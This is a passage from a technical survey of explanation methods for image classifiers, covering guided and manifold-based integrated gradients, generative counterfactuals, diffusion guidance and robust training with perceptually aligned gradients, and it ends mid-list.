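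**Results.** The main test was DiffID, for which higher is better. It takes the classifier's average confidence as pixels are restored to a blank image, most important first, and subtracts its average confidence as they are removed from the photograph in the same order. (Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, warn that such tests often use unrealistic images.)

| Dataset and classifier | Integrated Gradients | Enhanced | Manifold | Guided | Manifold-Aligned Guided |
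|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.346 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
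| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.328 |

The new method beat the other four in every row. IG2, which seeks out steep gradients instead of avoiding them, did better than the new method on pets with VGG16 (0.608) but worse in the other eight cases. On a larger sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, the new method's lead over Guided Integrated Gradients was small, 0.267 to 0.253.

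More surprisingly, Enhanced Integrated Gradients did worse than the ordinary straight line in all nine cases, and Manifold Integrated Gradients did worse in eight. Moving the path into latent space helped only when combined with guidance, which suggests that avoiding steep gradients matters at least as much as realism. The comparison may be unfair to Manifold Integrated Gradients, because Kim, Lim and colleagues allowed only two rounds of optimisation for each shortest path, but this limit does not affect Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which needs no optimisation.

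One possible reason guidance works better on codes than on pixels is that the images along the path are more realistic. Another is that each entry of a code controls a whole patch of the image, so attribution is concentrated in coherent regions, which could help in a test that restores and removes pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports cleaner attribution maps from a path built by matrix decomposition, without a generative model. Applying guidance to such a path would be a useful control.

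Of the four autoencoders, the one that reconstructed images most accurately had the lowest DiffID score on ImageNet with ResNet18. Across all datasets and classifiers, reconstruction error and DiffID had an average correlation of 0.41, so larger errors tended to go with better scores. If closeness to the true manifold were what mattered, we would expect the opposite, but four autoencoders are too few to settle the question.

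The method does pass one important check, because its attributions change when the classifier's parameters are randomised. Kim, Lim and colleagues found that the attributions changed more than those of any other method they tested, with a score of 0.63 against 0.31 for Guided Integrated Gradients and about zero for the other two latent-space methods. In flower photographs, the method also highlighted watermarks that often accompany particular species, so the autoencoder had not hidden the classifiers' reliance on them. An attribution takes about 5 seconds, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients and 47 for Manifold Integrated Gradients.

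### The normal component on a realistic path

A realistic path does not make the gradients along it tangent. Suppose that all data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and compare the models

$$f = x_1 + x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde f = x_1 + x_2 + 3\,(x_1 - x_2) .$$

The two models agree on all data. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the data, so no other path would be more realistic. The first model has gradient (1, 1) and gives each input a credit of 1. The second has gradient (4, −2), the sum of the same tangent component (1, 1) and a normal component (3, −3). Along the step (1, 1), the normal component adds 3 − 3 = 0 to the total, but it adds 3 to the first input's credit and −3 to the second's. The second model's attributions are therefore (4, −2) instead of (1, 1).

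Curved manifolds have the same problem. For a path along the circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), adding the earlier term $c\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$ to the model lowers the credit of $x_1$ by $c$ and raises that of $x_2$ by $c$. Any other path between the same points gives the same changes, because the added term is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$.

So the manipulation that Anders and colleagues used for fairwashing still works on a path made entirely of real data. Simpson and colleagues also note that Manifold Integrated Gradients does not guarantee a tangent attribution. The path does remove some of the normal component, since a pixel that never changes along it gets zero attribution. Removing the rest would require projecting each gradient onto the tangent space before multiplying it by the step. This would preserve completeness, because a tangent step is orthogonal to what the projection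 removes. In the example, it gives (1, 1) for both models. The three latent-space methods in the table all use the unprojected input gradient.

*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) addresses a related kind of noise by dividing each step's change in output among the features in proportion to their squared derivatives. For the second model, the squares are 16 and 4, so the total of 2 splits into 1.6 and 0.4. This removes the negative credit, but the normal component still distorts the split.

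### The two ends of the path

A path that starts at a black image cannot lie entirely on the manifold of photographs, because a black image is not a photograph. Zaher and colleagues found that their autoencoder could not reproduce pure black or white, so they added black and white images to its training data. This puts the baseline on the learned manifold, but the manifold then has to include a path from the black image to, for example, a photograph of a dog, passing through images that are not real photographs.

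Starting from a real photograph instead conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues' view that a baseline should contain no signal at all. Any real photograph shows something, and the attribution will partly reflect what it shows. They also warn against choosing a baseline only because its score is close to zero, since a slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still affect the explanation. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) replaces the path through single inputs with a path through distributions over inputs.

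A language model represents each word as a vector, and almost no point on a line between two such vectors corresponds to a word. A straight path between two realistic texts therefore passes through unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero vector as the baseline and accept that it is not a valid input. Their attributions were useful despite the unrealistic path. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

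A linear model shows how much freedom Simpson and colleagues have when they search for the baseline that gives the most tangent attribution. With $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 0) on the circle, the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, 0), which are entirely normal. The baseline (1, −1) gives (0, 1), which are entirely tangent. The model is the same, but the second attribution explains why the output is 3 instead of 2, rather than 3 instead of 0. For a linear model with no zero weights, setting the baseline to $x'_i = x_i - a_i / w_i$ produces any desired attribution $a$.

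The other end of the path is also a problem, because a decoded path ends at the reconstruction of the photograph rather than the photograph itself. Completeness then accounts for the classifier's output on the reconstruction, which may differ from its output on the photograph. Kim, Lim and colleagues avoid this by replacing the last decoded image with the original. The final step then includes everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce, such as fine texture, and is generally not tangent to the decoded surface.

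It may contain more than that. In the published pseudocode, the 5% of code entries selected at each step can include entries that have already reached their targets. An entry whose derivative stays large may therefore hardly move until the last step, which makes up the whole remaining difference at once. Since the classifier's confidence also rises very late, this step could account for much of the credit. Running the classifier on the last decoded image would check this. If the output is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the photograph and close to 0 for the black image, about two thirds of the total credit comes from one straight jump.

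## Changing the input inside a generative model

An attribution map can only mark places in the existing image. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this limit with a hypothetical dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier could tell them apart by size alone. A map would highlight the object without showing whether its size or its shape mattered. A counterfactual for a square might be a larger square, which would show that the classifier relied on size.

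A generative model can produce such an image by encoding the input, following the classifier's gradient in latent space, and decoding the result.

### The objective and the search

Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactuals their standard objective in 2017. For an original input $x^*$ and a desired prediction $y'$, find

$$\min_x \; r(x^*, x) + \lambda \, \ell(f(x), y'),$$

where $r$ is a distance, $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ predicts $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this formula requires $x$ to be realistic. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, therefore replace $x$ with a decoded image $g(z)$ and search over the code $z$ instead.

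Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term as well. Their algorithm is short:

1. Encode the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the code.
3. Move the code a small step along this gradient and decode it.
4. Repeat until the probability passes a threshold, 0.99 in their main experiments, or give up after a fixed number of steps.

The result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early. In a comparison, the version that keeps the distance term produced images closer to the original, but an independently trained classifier assigned them to the target class less often, and they took longer to find.

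The unit circle, taken as the data manifold, shows why the same ascent in pixel space goes wrong. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, which equals 3 at (1, 0), and the target is 3.1. Ascent in the input space reaches the target at (1.03, 0.01), a step of about 0.03 that leaves the circle, while ascent along the circle has to travel about 0.12. Ascent in the input space can also reach any higher target, such as 4 at (1.3, 0.1), but ascent along the circle can't reach 4 because no point on it scores above 3.16. A photograph has so many directions normal to the data manifold that the change can be too small to see.

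Dombrowski and colleagues compared ascent in the input space with ascent in the latent space of a normalizing flow, using data along a helix in three dimensions with one class on the upper half and the other on the lower. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for ascent in the input space and 0.01 for ascent in the latent space.

### Why latent steps stay near the data

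To first order, a gradient step in latent space moves the image along $JJ^\top \nabla f$, where $J$ is the decoder Jacobian. Dombrowski and colleagues treat the decoder as a change of coordinates and analyze how $JJ^\top$ affects the normal component of the gradient.

The proof assumes that the data fill a layer of small thickness $\delta$ around the manifold, and uses coordinates that run either along the manifold or across it. In these coordinates, $JJ^\top$ splits into a block for the directions along the manifold and a separate factor for each direction across it. Each factor multiplies the matching component of the classifier's gradient, so to show that these components shrink, it is enough to prove that the factors are small.

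For flows, they prove that the factors shrink to zero as $\delta$ does if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the flow's distribution and that of the data is below some $\varepsilon < 1$. More than a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the generated images then lie inside the layer. The codes come from a Gaussian of ordinary width, so the flow must compress them strongly in the directions across the layer to fit them into it, and it compresses latent steps in the same way.

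In the simplest case, the flow is $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, \delta z_2)$, and $JJ^\top$ is diagonal with entries 1 and $\delta^2$. The linear model from earlier had the gradient (1, 3), with tangent component 1 and normal component 3. With $\delta = 0.01$, the latent step moves the input along (1, 0.0003).

The theorem covers plain gradient ascent, but the experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient so that all entries of the code move by similar amounts. This rescaling cancels one of the two factors of $\delta$. In the example, Adam's first step would move the input along about (1, 0.01), which is still a large reduction.

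The result for autoencoders and GANs needs stronger assumptions. Steps in latent space have no component in directions that the generator cannot produce. If the latent code has more entries than the data manifold has dimensions, however, the generator's surface also extends in some directions off the manifold. The theorem shows that latent steps shrink in those directions too, but only if the surface contains the whole data manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues' GAN for faces did not meet this condition, since it failed to reproduce an arm in one photograph.

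### What the searches changed

Dombrowski and colleagues turned handwritten fours into nines, non-blond celebrities in the CelebA dataset into blond ones, and healthy chest X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart. They also altered images of a shopping mall to raise or lower a network's count of pedestrians. With flows, the changes were mostly in the right places. The gap at the top of the four closed while stroke width and slant stayed the same, and the centre of the X-rays brightened as if the heart had grown.

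The difference between latent ascent and pixel ascent is clearest in the pedestrian task. After pixel ascent, the network marked heads where there were no people and missed people in plain view. Latent ascent added pedestrians at the edges of the picture and around dark areas, and a second, separately trained network counted roughly the same number as the first.

For the other datasets, they used support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, as the independent check. Latent counterfactuals convinced these much more often than pixel-space adversarial examples did. This is their best quantitative evidence, because the second classifier played no part in the search. The other measurements are harder to interpret:

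| Measure | Fours to nines, pixel ascent | Fours to nines, latent ascent | Faces, pixel ascent | Faces, latent ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance from the original | 2.54 | 4.82 | 2.84 | 19.10 |
| Latent distance from the original | 41.86 | 35.26 | 473.72 | 138.35 |
| IM1 | 1.603 | 1.056 | 1.144 | 0.807 |

On faces, the counterfactuals moved much further in pixel space but much less in latent space, as the theory predicts. On digits, the latent distances barely differ. Dombrowski and colleagues also report an average latent distance of 39.91 between a counterfactual and fours in general, so by this measure a counterfactual is almost as far from its original as from the average four.

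IM1 is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class, divided by the error of one trained only on the original class. A low value means the image looks like the target class. The value of 1.056 for digits means the autoencoder trained on fours still reconstructs a typical counterfactual about as well as the one trained on nines.

### Separating the attributes

A latent search can change several attributes together, and it isn't obvious which of them affect the classifier's output. Joshi and colleagues used this to detect bias. They trained one network to distinguish black hair from blond on all CelebA faces with either hair color, and another on black-haired men and blond women only. They then made counterfactuals for both and recorded how often a separate gender classifier assigned a different gender from the original's. This happened for 17% of faces with the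 ordinary network and 43% with the biased one. Among blond women, the rate rose from 5% to 50%.

The two networks' rates can be compared because the networks shared a generator, but a single rate is much harder to interpret. Even with the ordinary network, the apparent gender changed for 46% of black-haired men. The reported rates imply that only about 6% of the blond faces belonged to men, so the network may have learned to associate blond hair with women, or the generator may have been trained on few examples of blond men.

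Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, replace the search with a trained generator. It takes an image and a requested classifier output, and returns a version of the image that should receive that output. A user can raise the requested output in steps and watch the image cross the decision boundary. Training rewards realistic images, outputs that match the request, and edits that can be undone by reversing the request. Each new classifier needs a new generator, and *DISSECT* (2021) points out that the method finds only one path from one class to the other. If a classifier uses both ear shape and eye size, the path will tend to change both.

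*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which searches for the attributes one at a time. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-resolution images whose internal "style" values often control single visible properties. Ordinary StyleGAN2 training does not involve the classifier, so the generator may omit details the classifier uses, such as small signs of disease in a retina. StylEx therefore adds a penalty whenever the classifier's output on a reconstruction differs from its output on the original.

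After training, StylEx raises and lowers each style value across many images and records the average effect on the class score. It keeps the value with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that value is enough, and repeats the process on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found attributes including an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or drooping ears. The search runs the classifier many times but needs no gradient. A generator could in principle satisfy the added penalty with faint patterns that affect the classifier but that a viewer would not notice.

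*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also changes one component at a time without gradients. It first trains a linear model with weights $w$ to imitate the classifier in latent space. To reverse that model's score for a code $z$ using only the component direction $v_k$, it adds

$$\delta = -\frac{2 \, w^\top z}{w^\top v_k} \, v_k .$$

The edit is easy to compute, but it becomes very large when the component hardly affects the score. If $w^\top z = 1$ and $w^\top v_k = 0.01$, the code moves 200 units along $v_k$, probably far outside the region of realistic images. The explanation also depends on how well the linear model approximates the classifier.

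### Removing one named feature

Sometimes the question is whether a classifier uses a particular feature that people already understand. Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher (2024), in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, remove the feature and see how much accuracy falls. They write the feature as a differentiable function $h$ of the image, such as the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. They then move each image's code along the gradient of that feature,

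$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \pm J^\top \nabla h(g(z)),$$

until the feature reaches its average value over the dataset. The classifier's own gradient plays no part. After every image has the same hippocampal volume, the classifier can no longer use volume to separate patients from healthy people.

In a test on brain scans from 925 people, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.821 on the original images and 0.816 on the VAE's reconstructions, so encoding did little harm. It changed as follows when Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time:

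| Feature removed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 0.530 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.798 |
| Average brightness | 0.806 |
| Random linear feature | 0.816 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the classifier depends heavily on volume or on something that changes with it. Removing volume by following the gradient in pixel space instead lowered accuracy only to 0.772. This looks like another form of the adversarial problem, in which small unrealistic changes satisfy the formula for volume while the classifier still classifies the scan as a patient's.

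The qualification "something that changes with it" is needed because a small latent step along the gradient of $h$ changes any other feature $q$ in proportion to $\nabla q^\top JJ^\top \nabla h$, which is zero only if the two features have orthogonal gradients in latent space. The separate tests of brightness and aspect ratio help narrow the possibilities, since removing those features did little damage.

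Small drops in accuracy are weaker evidence that the removed feature matters. Jin and colleagues also tested images of ellipses whose two classes differed only in aspect ratio. Removing aspect ratio reduced accuracy from 0.854 on the reconstructions to 0.494, as it should. But removing the ellipse's vertical position, which is unrelated to the classes, also reduced it to 0.750, slightly below the 0.786 for random linear features.

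### Adversarial changes that stay realistic

Suppose a latent search alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog, but the result is still a realistic photograph of a cat. The image is a counterfactual by Dombrowski and colleagues' criterion, because it lies on the data manifold, but an adversarial example by Freiesleben's, because the classifier is wrong. It exposes a real error in the classifier but does not show how the classifier distinguishes cats from dogs.

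Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that latent searches often end this way on high-resolution images, and identify three causes. Most searches treat latent space as flat, although the generator distorts it, so they drift towards unrealistic images. They also follow the local slope from a single starting point, and can get stuck in the first adversarial region they reach. A powerful generator can also produce images that are close to the original by a weak measure, such as pixel distance, without making a meaningful change.

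Zaher and colleagues define the manifold as the set of images the generator can produce, so every decoded image is on it. Drifting "off the manifold" must therefore mean reaching places where the generator's images depart from real photographs, presumably at codes that were rare in training. This is compatible with Dombrowski and colleagues' theorems, which assume a well-trained generator and describe the direction of a small step rather than the end of a long search.

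**The metric.** Zaher and colleagues measure distance with a second network, trained to resist adversarial perturbations. If $h_k$ denotes the activations of its $k$th chosen layer, with $N_k$ entries, a small change $v$ to the image has the squared length

$$\|v\|_R^2 = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k} \, \| J_{h_k} v \|^2 ,$$

where $J_{h_k}$ is the Jacobian of those activations with respect to the image. For a path of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$, the corresponding energy is

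$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k} \, \big\| h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \big\|^2 .$$

A path with low energy changes the robust network's features gradually and without detours. It approximates a geodesic, the shortest path under this metric.

**The search.** The method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, starts from two real images:

1. Encode the original and any image of the target class, and connect their codes with a straight line.
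2. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them to minimize $E$.
3. Release the far end and minimize $E$ plus the classification loss, giving the loss more weight as the search goes on.
4. At intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the original and already receives the target prediction. Make it the new end, fill in the shortened path, and continue.

The counterfactual therefore starts as a real dog and moves towards the cat, whereas the other searches start at the cat and look for anything the model classifies as a dog.

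This starting point may matter more than the metric. Zaher and colleagues say that the metric penalizes brittle directions, but it assigns a small length to any change that barely affects the robust network's response. Such changes include imperceptible ones that fool the ordinary classifier, so minimizing the distance does not by itself exclude adversarial examples. Starting from a real target image makes them less likely, and Zaher and colleagues call the initialization critical.

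The table gives results for animal faces with StyleGAN2. REVISE is a later version of Joshi and colleagues' search with a distance term. Plain latent ascent is Dombrowski and colleagues' method. The Riemannian searches correct each step for the generator's distortion, using distances in pixels or in the classifier's features. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The semantic margin is positive when a counterfactual lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space.

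| Method | Pixel distance (ℓ2) | Robust distance | FID | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent ascent | 1.49 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Riemannian, pixels | 1.32 | 1.85 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
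| Perceptual geodesics | 1.14 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE changed the most predictions and stayed closest to the original images in pixels, but it had the worst robust FID and the lowest semantic margin. How often a method changes predictions is therefore a poor guide to whether its images are useful counterfactuals.

The new method's advantage is largest on the robust measures, which resemble what it optimizes. Zaher and colleagues reduced this overlap by computing the robust distance with a different robust network. The method's lead is smaller on ordinary FID, which does not favor it in this way. The other searches start only from the original image, so the table does not show how much of the advantage comes from the metric and how much from the starting point.

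### Guidance that drifts during denoising

Researchers began using diffusion models for counterfactuals in 2022, in papers such as *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. These models build an image over many denoising steps, so the classifier has to guide the image during that process. At each step, the method estimates the clean image, computes the classifier's gradient at that estimate, and uses it to adjust the noisy image. To stay near an existing photograph, a method can add only part of the noise and denoise from there. *CLEAR* (2026) does this in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder and limits the classifier's feedback to an editable region. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, extend diffusion counterfactuals to models that predict a number instead of a class. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, use large pretrained generators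 without retraining them for each dataset, smooth the latent gradients to stabilize the search, and apply masks to obtain several different counterfactuals.

Strong guidance can overpower the denoising that is supposed to keep images realistic. Lee and Lee (2026) trace much of this problem to what the diffusion model predicts, in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*. Let the noisy image be $z_t = t x + (1 - t)\epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is pure noise, and $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. A model may predict $x$ directly, or it may predict $\epsilon$ or the "velocity" $x - \epsilon$, from which the method calculates $x$. That calculation multiplies an error in the predicted noise by $(1 - t)/t$, and an error in the predicted velocity by $1 - t$. At $t = 0.05$, these factors are 19 and 0.95, compared with 1 for direct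 prediction.

By these factors alone, velocity prediction should do best. It doesn't, and Lee and Lee attribute this to differences in the size of the prediction errors themselves. Noise fills every dimension of the input, and velocity contains that noise, so errors in predicting either one grow with the square root of the number of pixels. Errors in predicting clean data grow with the square root of the manifold's dimension, which is much smaller.

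They tested this on two crossed lines placed in a 512-dimensional space, using networks that differed only in what they predicted. They also guided four large image generators towards 143 bird species and used FID to compare the results with real photographs of each species. The bird scores below are for three of those generators, at settings where a separate classifier recognized about 26.6% of the images as the intended species.

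| Model predicts | Crossed lines: share of samples near the data | Birds: FID to real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 93.3% | 32.9 |
| Velocity | 21.5% | 34.7 |
| Noise | 0.5% | 38.1 |

The crossed-lines experiment is cleaner than the bird experiment, in which the noise and velocity models share an architecture but the clean-image model is larger and works on pixels rather than codes. Results from a fourth generator, which predicts velocity in pixel space, support Lee and Lee's reading. Its FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance but worsened to 47.7 under strong guidance, while the clean-image model's FID kept improving.

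Under strong guidance, the classifier recognized 29.6% of the noise model's birds and 26.0% of the clean-image model's. However, the noise model's birds were further from real photographs and repeated the same few poses and dark backgrounds. Lee and Lee found that 15 of 17 recent papers on such guidance used no measure that would detect this.

Their experiments generate images from pure noise. The damage to counterfactuals may be smaller, because a method that starts from a half-noised photograph, at $t = 0.5$, never multiplies the noise error by more than 1. Such a method also has less freedom to change the large-scale structure of the image, which the noisiest steps determine.

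### Detail that comes from the generator

A sharp, convincing counterfactual can contain a lot of detail that the classifier never received. Dombrowski and colleagues used StyleGAN to generate faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but reduced them to 64 by 64 before passing them to the classifier, so each pixel it received corresponded to 256 in the displayed image. StyleGAN generated individual strands of blond hair because real hair has them, but they could have affected the classifier's decision only through their average colour.

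The same happens on a larger scale when a search alters the background. Dombrowski and colleagues excluded the encoding error by comparing their GAN counterfactuals with the decoded original instead of the photograph, but the search still changed the backgrounds noticeably. To find out whether such a change affects the classifier's output, one has to make it separately, as StylEx does with its style values, and run the classifier again.

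## Training classifiers whose gradients follow the data

The methods described so far constrain the explanation of a fixed classifier. The alternative is to train the classifier so that its raw input gradient lies closer to the tangent space. Researchers usually do this by making the classifier robust, so that small changes to the input barely alter its output.

### Three kinds of robust training

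Adversarial training replaces each training image with the slightly altered copy on which the classifier does worst. If $\ell$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ the largest perturbation allowed, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big) \Big].$$

Before each update, an attack called projected gradient descent changes the perturbation $\delta$ in several steps to increase the loss, pulling $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the limit. The update then reduces the loss on the perturbed image.

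Gradient-norm regularisation keeps the original images and adds a penalty, $\lambda \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, to the loss.

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's output with its average over noisy copies of the image, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + u)]$, where $u$ is Gaussian noise. The network usually trains on noisy images as well. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

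$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + u)],$$

which is the SmoothGrad formula. Apart from sampling error, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, which is not the classifier it is supposed to explain.

None of these methods uses a model of the data manifold. They penalise sensitivity in every direction alike, so it isn't obvious why they should shrink the normal component in particular. The earlier linear example, with all data on the line $x_2 = 0$, suggests a reason. Ordinary training ended at the weights (1, 3), because nothing in the data affected the second one. Suppose the target equals $x_1$ and the average of $x_1^2$ is 1. With the gradient penalty, the expected loss is

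$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda (w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

and its minimum is at $w_1 = 1/(1 + \lambda)$ and $w_2 = 0$. Removing $w_2$ costs no accuracy, while shrinking $w_1$ does. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights are (0.91, 0), so the gradient is tangent and the model still works. With $\lambda = 10$ they are (0.09, 0), and the model hardly responds to its input at all.

Without a penalty, $w_2$ stays at 3, but even a tiny penalty removes it if training runs long enough. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for very wide two-layer networks. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, adversarial training selects, from the classifiers with the best possible accuracy, one that balances simplicity against small gradients. If the attack limits the change to each pixel, training keeps the sum of the absolute derivatives small. Penalties of that kind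 tend to set many entries to zero, which would explain why the saliency maps of such networks are sparse. A sparse gradient is not necessarily tangent to the data manifold, though, because most realistic changes involve many pixels at once.

### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training had an unexpected effect on gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks after only scaling and clipping them. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. They then changed images by following the gradient up to a distance of 40 on ImageNet, compared with 1 in training. The ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original image, while the adversarially trained ones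 produced images that often looked like another class.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust classifier's gradients to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to the photographs of one class, then followed the gradient towards that class. On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score is higher when another classifier recognises the images confidently. Their FID, where lower is better, was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high Inception Score to the images being, in effect, adversarial examples that also work on other classifiers. So the gradients contain a lot of recognisable structure, but following them does not keep an image on the data manifold the way a good generator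 does.

Robust training also does not guarantee that a classifier uses the object. Santurkar and colleagues found that some of their robust classifiers for horses and zebras did not produce meaningful translations between images of the two animals, apparently because they relied on backgrounds.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave perceptually-aligned gradients their name and showed that adversarial training is not the only way to get them. They used randomized smoothing on ImageNet and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. Following these gradients produced features of the target class, but the features did not always form a coherent object. One synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With more noise, the features tended to form one object instead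 of being scattered, but more noise also makes a smoothed classifier less accurate.

The evidence so far comes from visual inspection, but measurements by Bordt and colleagues also support the claim. On MNIST32, adversarial training raised the mean tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68, more than any attribution method achieved on the ordinary network. It also improved alignment on the other three datasets they compared, and it avoided the decline in alignment that occurs later in ordinary training.

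The improvement is large, but a gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.68 still has 54% of its squared length off the manifold. One could also project a robust network's gradient, and it would lose much less than a standard network's gradient does.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues try to explain the phenomenon with their result about slight Gaussian noise. They call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes much less in response to the part of the noise normal to the manifold than to the noise as a whole. The ratio of the two average squared changes equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is normal to the manifold, so an off-manifold robust model is one whose gradient is aligned with the manifold.

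The derivation is short. To first order, the response to noise $u$ is $\nabla f \cdot u$. Every entry of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the entries are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \sigma^2 I$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(\nabla f \cdot u)^2] = \nabla f^\top \, \mathbb{E}[uu^\top] \, \nabla f = \sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2.$$

Let $P_\perp$ project onto the normal directions. If the model receives only the normal part of the noise, its response is $\nabla f \cdot P_\perp u = (P_\perp \nabla f) \cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2 \|P_\perp \nabla f\|^2$. Dividing this by the first average cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the normal directions.

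The result is close to a restatement, because the gradient has a small component normal to the data manifold exactly when the model responds little to small changes in that direction. It does not explain why training would produce such a model.

**The best possible classifier.** The second theorem of Srinivas and colleagues places the gradients of the best possible classifier, called Bayes-optimal, on the signal manifold. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

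$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x) \, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

If a component $c(x)$ of these density gradients is the same for every class, it contributes $c(x) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, c(x) = 0$, because the probabilities sum to 1. An irrelevant background therefore cancels, as does the steep fall in density away from the manifold, provided the density falls equally for all classes.

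If the data lie on a perfectly thin manifold, the optimal classifier is undefined off the manifold and has no normal derivative, so Srinivas and colleagues assume slightly blurred data. Their definition of the signal also doesn't quite guarantee the cancellation, because it requires only that the pixels outside the signal, taken by themselves, are independent of the label. For example, if two pixels are each bright or dark at random and the label records whether they match, either pixel alone is independent of the label. One of them could then count as irrelevant, even though the best classifier needs both. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as that signal and background are independent within each class.

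The first theorem holds for trained networks too, but the second covers only the ideal classifier. Neither shows that robust training produces readable gradients, so Srinivas and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that robust training makes networks off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold, and the second, a revised hypothesis, is that gradients are readable if and only if they lie on that manifold. To support the first hypothesis, they extend their reasoning from the linear example to networks, arguing that only the tangent part of a gradient penalty competes with accuracy, not the normal part. In a network, however, the same parameters affect both parts, so training may be unable to reduce one without changing the other. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation.

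**Three regimes.** To test the hypotheses, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. An autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions supplied the tangent spaces. They perturbed images by a fixed distance along random tangent or random normal directions and recorded how far the class probabilities moved. They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model. Three regimes appeared, whichever kind of training they used:

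- With weak robust training, networks were accurate but responded more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones, and their gradients looked noisy.
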